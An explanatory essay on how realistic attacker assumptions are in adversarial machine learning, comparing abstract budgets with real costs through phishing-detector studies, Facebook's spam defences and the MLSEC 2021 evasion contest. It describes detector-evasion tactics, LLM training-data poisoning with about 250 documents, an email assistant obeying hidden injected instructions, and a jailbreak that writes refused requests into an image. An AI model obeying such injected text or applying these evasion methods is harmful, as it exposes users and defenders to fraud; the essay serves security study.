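# How realistic are assumed attackers? Stating attacks on machine learning in dollars, time and effort

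## How research describes an attacker, and what an attack costs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Spammers reword messages until a filter lets them through. Other attackers plant false examples in a company's training data, copy a commercial model by sending it many questions, or talk a chatbot into giving help that its developer trained it to refuse. Research papers usually describe attackers by limits that suit an experiment, such as how far they may alter an input, how many questions they may send, or what share of the training data they control. Real attackers are limited mainly by money, time and skill. How well the experimental limits represent these practical ones has been disputed for years.

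### From a trained model to an adversarial example

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained model then handles new inputs. For example, a spam filter computes a score from numbers that describe a message and blocks the message if the score is above a threshold.

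Suppose a small spam filter uses three numbers, each between 0 and 1: how much of the message concerns money, how many of its words the recipient also uses, and how many links it contains. The weights are 2, −1 and 3. A spam message with the values 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 scores (2 × 0.5) − (1 × 0.8) + (3 × 0.2) = 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the filter blocks it.

The gradient of the score lists how fast the score rises as each input rises. This filter is a linear classifier, which only multiplies and adds, so its gradient is just the list of weights. A spammer who has that list knows to lower the first and third inputs and raise the second. Changing each input by 0.02 in this way lowers the score by 0.02 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.12. Three such steps take the score from 0.8 to 0.68, then 0.56, then 0.44, and the message gets through, although no input has moved by more than 0.06. The altered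 message is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed, usually only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation for why slight changes are enough, which had been a puzzle. If an input consists of n numbers, the weights have an average size of m, and each number may move by ε (epsilon), the score can move by ε × m × n. In the toy filter, that is 0.06 × 2 × 3 = 0.36. With 3,000 numbers, changes of 0.00006 would shift the score just as far, and a photograph contains many more. Real models are not linear, but they are close enough for the same method to work. The researchers moved every pixel of an image by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With a change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple classifier of handwritten digits got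 99.9% of the altered images wrong.

This method needs gradient access, the ability to compute how each small change of the input would change the output. Normally that requires the weights, which most companies keep on their own servers. Without the weights, an attacker can still work out the toy filter's gradient with four questions if the filter reveals its scores: one for the original message, and one after a small nudge to each input. Doing the same for a photograph would take a question for every number in it. Attackers can also train a substitute model on similar data, compute gradients on the substitute and send the result to the real target. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of attacks on training data, note that under mild conditions such attacks often carry over to the target.

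### Threat models and abstract budgets

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can do and will try. These four parts are usually called goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. A spammer's goal is to get mail delivered, while a saboteur might want the filter to block genuine mail. Knowledge ranges from perfect (the weights, the training data and the defences) through limited to zero, though many papers still use the older terms white-box, grey-box and black-box. Capability is what the attacker can control or access. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes six capabilities, including control of some training data, control of the inputs to a finished model, and query access, which means sending inputs and seeing the answers. Strategy is how the attacker uses this knowledge and capability to reach the goal, such as by following the gradient or swapping words by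 trial and error.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), an influential guide to testing defences, argues that claims about a defence made without a threat model are either unfalsifiable or immediately false, since an attacker with no limits can always win. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit can replace a cat with a dog. Researchers therefore state an attacker's capability as a number, usually one of three. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a recent survey, still lists all three. These are abstract budgets, which limit the attacker in units of the experiment rather than in money, time or skill.

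The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. If x is the original and x′ the altered version, the rule is D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between them. One common choice of D is the largest change to any single number, which is 0.06 for the spam message above. Another is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, which is about 0.10 for the same message.

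The query budget q is the number of inputs the attacker may send to the model. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) uses it, along with ε, to measure the attacker's capability.

The poisoning rate, p, is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If the attacker plants 1,000 of a million training examples, p = 0.1%. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, to get one specific input misclassified, or to install a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

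These units let laboratories compare defences tested at the same ε, and their exact limits make proofs possible. In the toy filter, no attacker with a perturbation budget of ε can lower the score by more than 6ε, so a message that scores 0.8 stays blocked against every attacker with ε below 0.05, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet. For large models, finding the exact worst case usually takes too much computation, but *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains how to bound it. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a mathematical certificate gives an upper bound. Nobody can issue such a certificate in dollars, because nobody can rule out a cheaper attack.

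For a similar reason, researchers often assume that attackers have perfect knowledge. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. A defence that survives an attacker with perfect knowledge also survives anyone who knows less, but the reverse is not true.

Carlini and his co-authors concede that a threat model that caps the size of an attacker's changes at ε is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well. They argue that if a model fails against tiny changes, it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a model that withstands tiny changes is secure. For malicious software, the size of the change hardly matters as long as the program still does its harm. A size limit is even harder to apply to text, because changing one word can reverse a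 sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. People who attack chatbots may also type whatever they want. In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues found that automated attacks on language models still did worse than people, so even automated tests with a nominally unlimited budget revealed little about what a determined person could do.

The poisoning rate, the percentage of training data that is poisoned, can misrepresent the effort an attack takes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted malicious documents in the training data. About 250 documents compromised all of the models to a similar degree, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoning rate makes the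 attack on the largest models look more than 20 times as hard to notice, even though the attacker has to write and place the same number of documents.

### What an attack costs

The other way to state capability is by attack cost, meaning everything the attacker spends to succeed. The obvious parts are computation and fees for accounts, subscriptions and domain names. Working hours and skill are often the larger part and harder to count. The risk of being caught also matters, as does elapsed time when a defender may change the system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is among the papers that call for every threat model to include such costs.

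Estimates rarely cover all of these parts. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), on choosing the most damaging examples to plant in a model's training data, puts the computation for one small benchmark at about 76 hours on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most machine learning, or roughly $150 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This figure leaves out the salaries of the people who devised the method and the effort of getting the planted data accepted. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), on an attack against fact-checking systems in which ordinary users vote, gives a fuller estimate that adds up the costs of training a model, acquiring accounts and casting votes. It still omits the risk of being caught, because it assumes the accounts are disposable.

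For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worthwhile when the probability of success times the gain exceeds the cost. If one attempt in 50 succeeds and a success brings in $500, an average attempt earns $10, so an attempt must cost less than that. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that the cost must include finding suitable victims and turning access into cash. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password also needs an accomplice to receive the money and forward it in a form that can't be reversed. Finding victims can cost even more. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, they must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else.

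The same arithmetic helps explain why most people escape most of the attacks that are technically possible. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This may sometimes work, but learning the names of a million dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield. One-time costs also matter, because attackers who have paid a large sum to develop a tool want to use it on as many targets as possible before they pay for another. Allodi and Massacci's model of attackers, built on this idea, predicts that mass attackers will stick to a few easy weaknesses and be slow to take up new ones. They found that pattern in records of real attacks.

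The rule works less well for a hostile government or a vandal, whose gain has no market price. One can still compare the cost with the resources such an attacker is likely to have. Cryptographers do this with the work factor, the effort needed to break a system. There are about 309 million six-letter passwords in lower case. A person who types one guess every five seconds would need about 49 years to try them all, while a computer that tests a million a second would need about five minutes. Such a password therefore protects only against the first attacker. Modern ciphers have at least 2^128 possible keys, and no computer that anyone could build could try them all.

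As NIST points out, cryptographers can often prove security under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use. The published price of an attack on a model is therefore the price of the cheapest attack anyone has tried so far, and a cleverer attacker may pay less. This is one reason some researchers distrust effort as a measure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. The objection seems right at that scale, since ten seconds of computing costs almost nothing. It is weaker when the price rises from $1,000 to $10,000, an increase that a government could easily afford but that would put most spammers out of business.

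### The model and the system around it

The cost of an attack also depends on what the attacker has to beat. The model is only the trained function, but attackers face the whole system that a company builds around it. Even the toy filter would need a program that turns each message into three numbers (preprocessing), so a spammer could not set those numbers directly and would have to write a real message that produces them. The mail company would probably also add fixed rules, such as a list of banned senders, and have staff review messages that users report.

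A system might also limit how many messages one account can send, so the number of queries an attack needs determines how much time or how many accounts it takes. If the limit is 100 queries a day per account, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days with one account. An attacker with 100 accounts can finish in a day, and the cost of the attack then depends on the price of accounts.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, observe that the vast majority of papers on adversarial examples study a neural network on its own. The rest of the system can make an attack harder, as the rate limit does, but it can also give the attacker an easier way in. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report on Microsoft's red team, employees who attack the company's own products to find their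 weaknesses. They describe an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer who has an email address but no access to the model can send that user an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant may obey them and present a malicious link.

### Two complaints

One complaint from critics of the field is that research assumes powers real attackers lack. Gradient access is the standard example, because most commercial systems do not offer it. In the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini said that someone trying to get past a real content filter gets few queries and doesn't know the model or the preprocessing. Malware writers get almost no queries.

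This complaint fits some areas better than others. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has gradient access. The newer literature on AI agents (models that use tools and act on a user's behalf) mostly assumes attackers with little access to the model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counts 77 papers on threats to agents that state what access the attacker has. Of these, 51.9% allow only queries and another 27.3% allow no access to the model at all. The survey cautions that researchers may favour such attacks partly because they are convenient to study, and that the assumed access is a poor guide to the attacker's resources. An attack that needs only queries can still require a great many of them, or weeks of an expert's time.

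The other complaint is that researchers overlook easy attacks. The Microsoft team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted images and text usually refused requests for illegal content when they came as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the same request across an image. That takes a minute in any drawing program, but a perturbation budget would rule it out because large letters change the image too much.

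The two complaints imply opposite errors in judging a system's security. If attackers lack the powers that papers assume, published attacks make systems look weaker than they are in practice. But an amateur may still break a system that passes every published test if attackers have cheap methods that papers ignore. Both can be true of the same system, and a defender cannot tell from ε, q and p alone which matters more.

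## Phishing pages that fooled a commercial detector

To find out which methods attackers really use, Apruzzese and colleagues, who want every threat model to include costs, started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

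That is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A journalist describing how someone got past a filter would probably not use either phrase, and most spam that gets through never makes the news. Companies also have little reason to publicise successful attacks against them. The researchers therefore went to a leading security company and examined the pages its phishing detector had trouble classifying.

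### How the detector sorts pages

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to get visitors to enter their passwords or card numbers. Browsers block pages whose addresses are on a list of known phishing sites, but these lists miss pages that have just gone up, so some security companies also analyse what a page looks like. The detector in this study combined several image classifiers to score how likely a page was to be phishing. One matched the logo to a brand, another compared the whole page with genuine ones, and another checked for forms that ask for input.

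In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe how a company they call Sigma uses such a score. Its system treats pages with a high score as phishing and lets pages with a low score through as harmless, because a page that resembles no known brand probably belongs to an unfamiliar business. Pages with a middling score go to human analysts, whose verdicts help improve the detector. Customers dislike warnings about genuine websites, so companies tune these systems to raise few false alarms and accept that more phishing gets through.

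In July 2022 the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. For the 40 web domains that phishers targeted most, the team found 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. Two researchers looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100. That took about 4,600 pages, or roughly one in 46. The rest had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a new logo or, as with Netflix, a background that keeps changing.

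### Old tricks against text recognition

The researchers then identified the tactics the phishers had used on each of the 100 pages. The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different visual logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
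| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Most of these tactics interfere with optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds the text in an image, separates it into characters and matches their shapes to letters. Phishers have used these tactics for decades. Blurring removes the sharp edges that mark where a letter ends, stretching changes its proportions, and cropping or masking removes part of it. A person still recognises the logo from its colour and general shape, and fills in whatever is missing.

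The detector must identify the brand a page imitates before it can tell that the page is fake. Suppose OCR reads a cropped "PayPal" as "ayPa", which is not the name of any brand. The page then looks less like an imitation of PayPal and more like the website of an unfamiliar business, so the phisher only has to make the brand unrecognizable to the software. One of the pages misspelled "password" as "Passwrd", which can defeat a search for login words in the same way.

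### Did anyone compute gradients?

None of these tactics needs gradient access, and a phisher would struggle to get useful feedback from the detector. They never see its score, and to learn its verdict they would have to subscribe to the company's product, open their own page and wait to see whether it ended up on the blocklist. Entrants in a contest that the same paper analyses got feedback much more easily, since they received a score for every page they tried.

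Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the tactics are unlikely to result from gradient computations, but concede that they can't be certain. Someone could have chosen a particular blur by testing hundreds on a substitute model, and the finished page would look much the same as one blurred by hand, so only the phisher could confirm which method was used.

The way the researchers chose the pages is a bigger problem. All of the pages had middling scores, but a really effective adversarial example would get a low score, pass as harmless and never reach an analyst. The researchers also picked out the 100 pages by eye, while the adversarial examples in most research papers contain changes too small to see. A page that looked exactly like the genuine one and still confused the detector might have made them suspicious, but they could easily have missed some. The study is good evidence that many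 phishers use simple tactics with some success, but it does not measure what share of all successful evasions these tactics account for.

A larger study does include pages that detectors missed completely. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected about 451,000 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, tested seven detectors from the research literature on them, and reviewed 6,000 of the misses by hand. One of the detectors, Phishpedia, compares the logo on a page with a list of known logos. Of the 1,000 Phishpedia misses they reviewed, 736 involved visible differences. The largest group, 194 pages, just had an outdated logo, which may be a sign of laziness rather than an attempt to evade detection.

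The other 264 pages had logos that closely resembled the genuine ones. Ji and colleagues examined 206 of these and found that 190 had a similarity score between 0.6 and 0.83, below the 0.83 that Phishpedia requires for a match. They suggest that this could indicate adversarial manipulation, but it doesn't seem to be strong evidence. Every page that the detector misses this way must score below the threshold, and a decent copy of a logo will usually score close to it, even if nobody altered it to evade detection. Phishers also had little reason to tune their pages against detectors that existed mainly in research papers.

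The same researchers compared the two kinds of attack directly. They altered the logos of 110 brands, pasted them back into screenshots of the brands' pages and paired these with lookalike web addresses such as "faceb00k". Phishpedia caught 68% of the pages with the original logos. When one of three standard gradient methods had altered the logos, including the method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, it caught 58% to 61%. Simple edits worked far better. Phishpedia caught 32% of the pages with a blurred logo, 18% with a recoloured one and 11% with no logo.

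Ji and colleagues tested the same altered logos on every detector, so an attacker who computed changes specifically for Phishpedia would probably do better than these figures suggest. But phishers don't usually know which detector they face. When they don't, anyone with an image editor can do better than someone using the standard gradient methods, at almost no cost.

### Do the pages fool people?

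A phishing page must also fool the visitor, who might be suspicious of a missing logo. Draganovic and colleagues tested this on 126 volunteers, using 18 phishing pages from the middle band of Sigma's detector and two genuine pages. They advertised the study as a survey about website content so that participants wouldn't be on their guard. For each screenshot, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it showed a webpage of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five about 4.5. A crude imitation of Netflix near the end averaged about 3.

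These ratings probably overstate the danger. The researchers had received hundreds of pages from Sigma, most of them poorly made, and deliberately included some very good ones, which they showed first. Someone might also agree that a screenshot shows Netflix but be unwilling to type a password into the page. The study included no ordinary phishing pages, so it can't show whether evading the detector made a page more or less convincing.

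Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* with 470 people in the United States. Each participant judged 15 screenshots, seven of which showed legitimate pages. For half of the participants, the other eight showed ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four evasive phishing pages that the researchers had made and four real evasive ones from the 100 screenshots that Apruzzese and colleagues had released. Participants recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the real evasive ones.

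The tricks that help a page evade the detector also seem to make people more suspicious. Of 100 visitors, an ordinary page deceives 49 and an evasive page 37, so the phisher loses about a quarter of the victims by using the evasive page. If the evasive page always got past the detector, it would still deceive more people whenever the detector kept more than about a quarter of visitors away from the ordinary page.

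This estimate is very rough. The researchers told participants to look for phishing, so both kinds of page would fool more people in everyday life. The screenshots didn't include web addresses, which might have helped some people spot the fakes. The comparison is also imperfect because the ordinary pages covered 15 brands and came from a dataset released in 2018, while the real evasive pages covered eight brands and dated from 2022. Yuan and colleagues also describe the evasive pages as having bypassed the detector, although the original study says only that the detector was uncertain about them. Pages that fool a detector completely might be better made than these, or even stranger.

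The researchers also trained their own detector, which caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine ones, and then altered phishing pages until they got past it. Participants recognised 85% of the pages with added typos as phishing, but only 50% to 56% of the pages with a new background image, extra images at the bottom or a password field that showed the password as people typed it, which is about the same as for ordinary phishing. When participants explained their ratings of the pages with a new background, only 4% of the comments mentioned the background.

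Researchers set a perturbation budget, which limits the size of a change, partly because they assume that people will notice large changes and overlook small ones. Yet people overlooked a new background, which changes most of the pixels on a page, and caught a typo, which changes very few.

### Four layers of defence at Facebook

A phisher gets little feedback, but a spammer on a social network might expect plenty, because each post either appears or doesn't. Many papers on evading spam filters assume a single classifier that examines the content and immediately reveals its decision. Under that assumption, an attacker without gradient access can improve a blocked image by trial and error, one small change at a time.

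David Freeman, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, and the paper describes how Facebook handles spam. A post has to get past four layers of defence, which the company calls automation, access, activity and application. The content classifier that research papers usually attack is part of the application layer.

A spammer who wants to post an advertisement with a pornographic image might need 10,000 attempts to find a version that the classifier accepts. If a script sends the attempts in quick succession, the automation layer will probably stop it, because that layer detects bots regardless of what they post. The spammer can slow down and spread the attempts over many accounts, but the access layer checks whether each poster gained access legitimately, in order to catch fake accounts, stolen accounts and stolen access tokens (digital keys that let a program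 act for a user).

If some of the accounts survive, the activity layer checks how fast each one acts, what kinds of actions it takes and how it interacts with other users. An account that keeps posting slightly different versions of the same image doesn't behave like a normal user. The layers also share information, so an account that the access layer rates as slightly suspicious may get a lower activity limit. The classifier's output matters only for posts that pass all these checks.

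By this point the spammer's feedback is also unreliable. Facebook doesn't reveal which layer blocked a post. It may remove the post, ban the account, demand a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) or wait before acting. The same image may get different responses at different times. Suppose the other layers block one post in five regardless of the image. A blocked post then no longer shows that the last change to the image was bad, so the spammer has to repeat each failed test. Three failures in a row would be fairly convincing, since an acceptable image would fail three times by chance in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But the extra posts make the accounts look more suspicious, which leads to more blocked posts and even less reliable feedback.

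The spammer could avoid all this by perfecting the image on a substitute model at home. That might get it past the classifier, but few people who see an advertisement for fake sunglasses buy a pair. A professional spammer must therefore still reach a large audience quickly to make money, and the activity layer is designed to detect this. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a patient spammer who imitates a normal user may get past this layer, but they expect such attacks to be rare because they take a lot of effort and each post earns very little.

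The paper gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops, so readers must take the system's effectiveness partly on trust. The argument also applies only to people who need to post in volume. Facebook expects most violations that reach the fourth layer to be small in scale and to come from real users, such as someone who posts hate speech from their own account. Because that person has a genuine account and normal habits, little except the classifier would stop them. An adversarial example that someone else had prepared could be useful to them.

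Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, made a similar argument about malicious software on Twitter in July 2022. He wrote that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for defenders to search for, not optimising an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, an academic who studies such attacks, replied that his group had never tried to beat a complete commercial product, only to show that some types of model were much less secure than others. Both positions seem reasonable, but only Berlin's is about what an attack costs.

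### Phishing in 2024 and 2025

*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,181 malicious emails that got past every filter at five companies and were reported by employees between January and October 2024. The companies receive more than 60 million emails a month, and their filters remove 17% of them. About 500 of the emails that employees report each month turn out to be malicious, or roughly one in every 100,000 delivered.

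About half of the malicious emails contained no link or other web content. These were typically the first step in a fraud, such as a fake supplier demanding payment of an overdue bill. Another 1,551 led to a working page with a fake login form. Of these, 1,137 imitated the login page of one of the five companies, so the attackers had prepared them for a specific target. Half of the web domains involved appeared in only one reported email.

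These attackers put considerable effort into evasion, but mostly to keep the security scanner from reaching the page. In 943 of 1,267 messages that aimed to steal login details (74%), the visitor first had to pass Turnstile, a free Cloudflare service that tests whether a visitor is a person or a program. Many legitimate websites use it, so it doesn't look suspicious. An automated scanner that fails the test never receives the fake login form, so the quality of its image classifier doesn't matter. In 151 messages, a script also checked whether the victim's email address was in the attacker's database. The researchers believe the page would load only for the intended recipient.

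Other tricks exploited differences between the scanner and the victim's device. Some emails contained a QR code, which people usually scan with their own phones, outside the company's defences. In 35 of these emails, the attackers put stray characters before the web address in the code. Phone cameras ignored these characters and opened the page. When the researchers tried the trick on three leading email security products in April 2024, two missed the link. Both can now extract links from such codes.

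One tactic looks a little like the attacks in research papers. In 103 messages, the linked pages contained code that shifted all their colours by four degrees on the colour wheel, a change that is hard to see. The researchers think the shift could be meant to confuse tools that compare pages by appearance. But the attackers used the same shift everywhere, so they didn't need gradients, queries or any knowledge of the detector. It probably took one line of code, and there is no evidence of how well it worked. The researchers' own comparison method relies mainly on brightness, so it should be largely unaffected.

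Half of the domains were at least 24 days old when the emails arrived, probably because filters distrust new ones. Boulila and colleagues cite 2020 measurements by Oest and colleagues, who found that a typical phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and that defenders identified it about nine hours after the first visit. An attacker may therefore need to fool a detector for only a few hours.

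The 2022 sample left out pages that fooled the detector completely. The email study includes such cases, but it leaves out every email that also fooled the employees, and nobody knows how many of those there were. The researchers also couldn't inspect the commercial filters, so they can't tell which trick got a particular message through.

Facebook's defenders expect careful attacks on a few targets to be rare. Phishing probably differs in its payoff, since a login to a large company's systems can be worth far more than a spam post and can justify weeks of preparation.

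Hoxhunt's *2025 Cyber Threat intelligence Report* supports the same conclusion for the following year. Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training, drew on millions of emails that passed filters in 2025 and were then reported by users. It found that attackers were using AI to improve familiar kinds of phishing, with cleaner language, more convincing formatting and better imitation of everyday business processes. The company profits from concern about phishing, but it had no obvious reason to play down more exotic attacks.

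Phishers have become more sophisticated since 2022, but not in the way most research on adversarial examples would suggest. Neither source reports attackers who computed gradients against a detector. Someone had to write the code that hides the phishing pages, but that code is reusable, and much of the rest is free. Both sources cover only phishing, and attackers may behave differently when they can see a model's output directly. For example, someone trying to break a chatbot's safeguards can read the reply within seconds and try again.

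## An evasion contest in which query counts misled

Phishers get little feedback from the detectors they face, but entrants in the anti-phishing track of the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) got plenty. Microsoft sponsored the competition, and the security company CUJO AI built the phishing detectors. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) sets out the rules and results. The organisers counted every entrant's queries and logged the dates of their submissions, so anyone can compare how many queries an attack used with how long it took.

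### Ten pages, seven detectors

Each entrant received ten made-up phishing pages as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. Seven detectors each read this code and returned a probability that the page was phishing. Entrants had to rewrite the code so that the probability fell below 0.1 while a screenshot of the page stayed identical. A page earned one point for each detector it got past, so a perfect score was 70. Ties went to the entrant with fewer queries. Showing one page to one detector counted as one query, so a complete entry took at least 70 queries.

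CUJO AI expected that a trick that fooled a detector on one page would usually fool it on all ten. To make the contest less all-or-nothing, it built detectors that were increasingly hard to beat. The easiest put no limits on its measurements of the page's code. The harder ones confined more and more of these measurements to a fixed range, so that entrants couldn't win by pushing one of them to an extreme.

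The contest ran for 42 days, from 6 August to 17 September, and a public leaderboard showed each entrant's points and query count. Four of the nine entrants got a perfect score, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used 47% fewer queries than third place and 97% fewer than fourth.

Judging by the rest of the leaderboard, the number of queries seems to be a poor guide to skill. The last-place entrant sent 110,222 queries and scored three points. The seventh-place entrant used 3.6 queries per point, against 4.6 for the winners, but scored only 36 points. CUJO AI's testers needed about 5,000 queries for a perfect score, although they knew something about how the detectors worked.

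It isn't even clear what counts as one query. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the winners of a parallel malware contest used one query for every two evasions, based on 600 queries, six detectors and 196 evasions. That ratio is correct only if testing a file against all six detectors counts as one query. By the same rule, a complete phishing entry would take 10 queries instead of 70.

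### The same contest in days

The organisers gave Apruzzese and colleagues their log of submissions. Ryan Reeves, who came third and worked alone, made his first submission on day 5 and was the first to reach a perfect score, on day 12. The fourth-placed entrant submitted pages from day 17 to day 42 and probably used a script, which would have required little human work. The runner-up and the winners made their first submissions on day 31. The runner-up finished on day 41 and the winners, two data scientists from the security company Kaspersky, on day 42, the last day of the contest.

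The entry with the fewest queries was therefore the last to succeed. Two people over 42 days is 84 person-days, 7 times Reeves's 12. Apruzzese and colleagues put the ratio at 8.

Neither figure measures work, because nobody recorded hours. The log lists only submissions, not individual queries. If we count from each team's first submission, the Kaspersky pair took 11 days each, or 22 person-days, and Reeves took 7, so the ratio falls to about 3. Either team may have started earlier or taken days off. CUJO AI's testers reached the maximum score after a few days of intense effort, so the winners may have worked far fewer than 84 days.

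In an appendix, Apruzzese and colleagues try to work out what the teams were doing. Kaspersky wrote that its pair had first considered submitting many pages, training copies of the detectors on the answers and attacking those copies offline. It said they dropped the idea when they saw that the leader already had a perfect score with 343 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account, because the pair had made a submission ten days before the 343-query score appeared. Seven hours after it appeared, the pair submitted nine pages that beat every detector. They had also known since day 12 that they would have to beat 608 queries.

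The leaderboard probably shaped the results. Once Reeves had finished, everyone knew that 608 queries was the number to beat, so it made sense to think for days to save a few dozen queries. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that contestants probably wouldn't have reached the two lowest counts without Reeves's score. They also think the runner-up needed at least 19 days, but that seems to be just the gap between Reeves's last submission and the runner-up's first, and what happened in between is unknown.

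A real phisher has no tie-break to win, so they could have stopped on day 12. Copying the detectors might also have been more sensible for a phisher, since it takes many queries but perhaps less human effort.

### Skill, and an attempt with gradients

Both published solutions depended on knowledge of web pages. Reeves went down a list of popular websites until he found one, Adobe's homepage, that all seven detectors classified as harmless, and then hid the phishing page inside its code. The Kaspersky pair, who worked on phishing detection, tried several disguises they had seen criminals use. They then guessed that the detectors relied on how often each character occurred, and mixed an encoded copy of the phishing page into an excerpt from the Bible. They said they used no adversarial machine-learning techniques as such.

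A different Kaspersky team did use such techniques in the malware contest. By Kaspersky's account, the team's three members trained a substitute model on public data and followed its gradient to alter the malicious files. The files fooled the substitute and several other models locally, but five of the six contest detectors caught them. The team then trained another model to find which file features mattered most, and changed those without using gradients. They finished sixth, partly because some altered files no longer behaved as they should. One team's experience isn't enough to judge how well gradient methods work, but it shows that an attacker can compute gradients on a substitute and gain almost nothing.

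### What the four entries might have cost

The table below estimates the cost of the four perfect entries. It is only an illustration, since nobody knows what the entrants spent. The estimates use $0.0015 per query, the upper end of the range that *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) gives for commercial services, and $400 per working day. For the top three, the working days are those between the first and last submission, doubled for the Kaspersky pair. The runner-up counts as one person. The three days for fourth place are a guess at the time needed to write and run a script. The last column shows the cost at $1 per query.

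| Entrant | Queries | Assumed working days | Cost at $0.0015 a query | Cost at $1 a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky (1st) | 320 | 22 | $8,800 | $9,120 |
| Runner-up (2nd) | 343 | 10 | $4,001 | $4,343 |
| Ryan Reeves (3rd) | 608 | 7 | $2,801 | $3,408 |
| Fourth place | 9,982 | 3 | $1,215 | $11,182 |

At the commercial price, ranking the four entries by total cost exactly reverses the official order. Queries cost less than a dollar for each of the top three entries and $15 for fourth place, so the totals depend almost entirely on the working days. The guess about how many days fourth place took matters most, because if someone had worked on that entry for all 25 days between its first and last submission, it would have cost about $10,000 and been the most expensive of the four.

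At $1 a query, the fourth-place entry goes from cheapest to most expensive, but the Kaspersky entry still costs more than twice as much as Reeves's. Ranking by cost matches the official order only when a query costs more than about $209, because the Kaspersky pair used just 23 fewer queries than the runner-up and spent an assumed 12 more days.

Queries can be that expensive when each one might give the attacker away, for example by getting a spammer's account closed or a phishing page blocklisted before the first victim sees it. The Kaspersky pair thought that having few queries probably made the contest a bit more realistic. So the number of queries is a reasonable measure of the attacker's risk of exposure, though it is a poor measure of what the attack costs.

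The following year, in 2022, the organisers stopped scoring queries and set no limit on them. The phishing detectors received 78,214 queries, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022). Even then, the winner of the phishing track wasn't the entrant who sent the most.

The table also doesn't account for attackers reusing a method. Reeves's method worked on all ten pages, so his $2,801 comes to about $280 a page. A criminal who reused it on 10,000 pages would pay about 28 cents a page, provided that defenders didn't learn to recognise it first.

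### How papers count cost

To find out whether researchers consider such costs, Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them, and two members of the team read each one independently. Of the 88, 27% didn't mention cost, 16% mentioned it without measuring it, and 57% measured it in some way.

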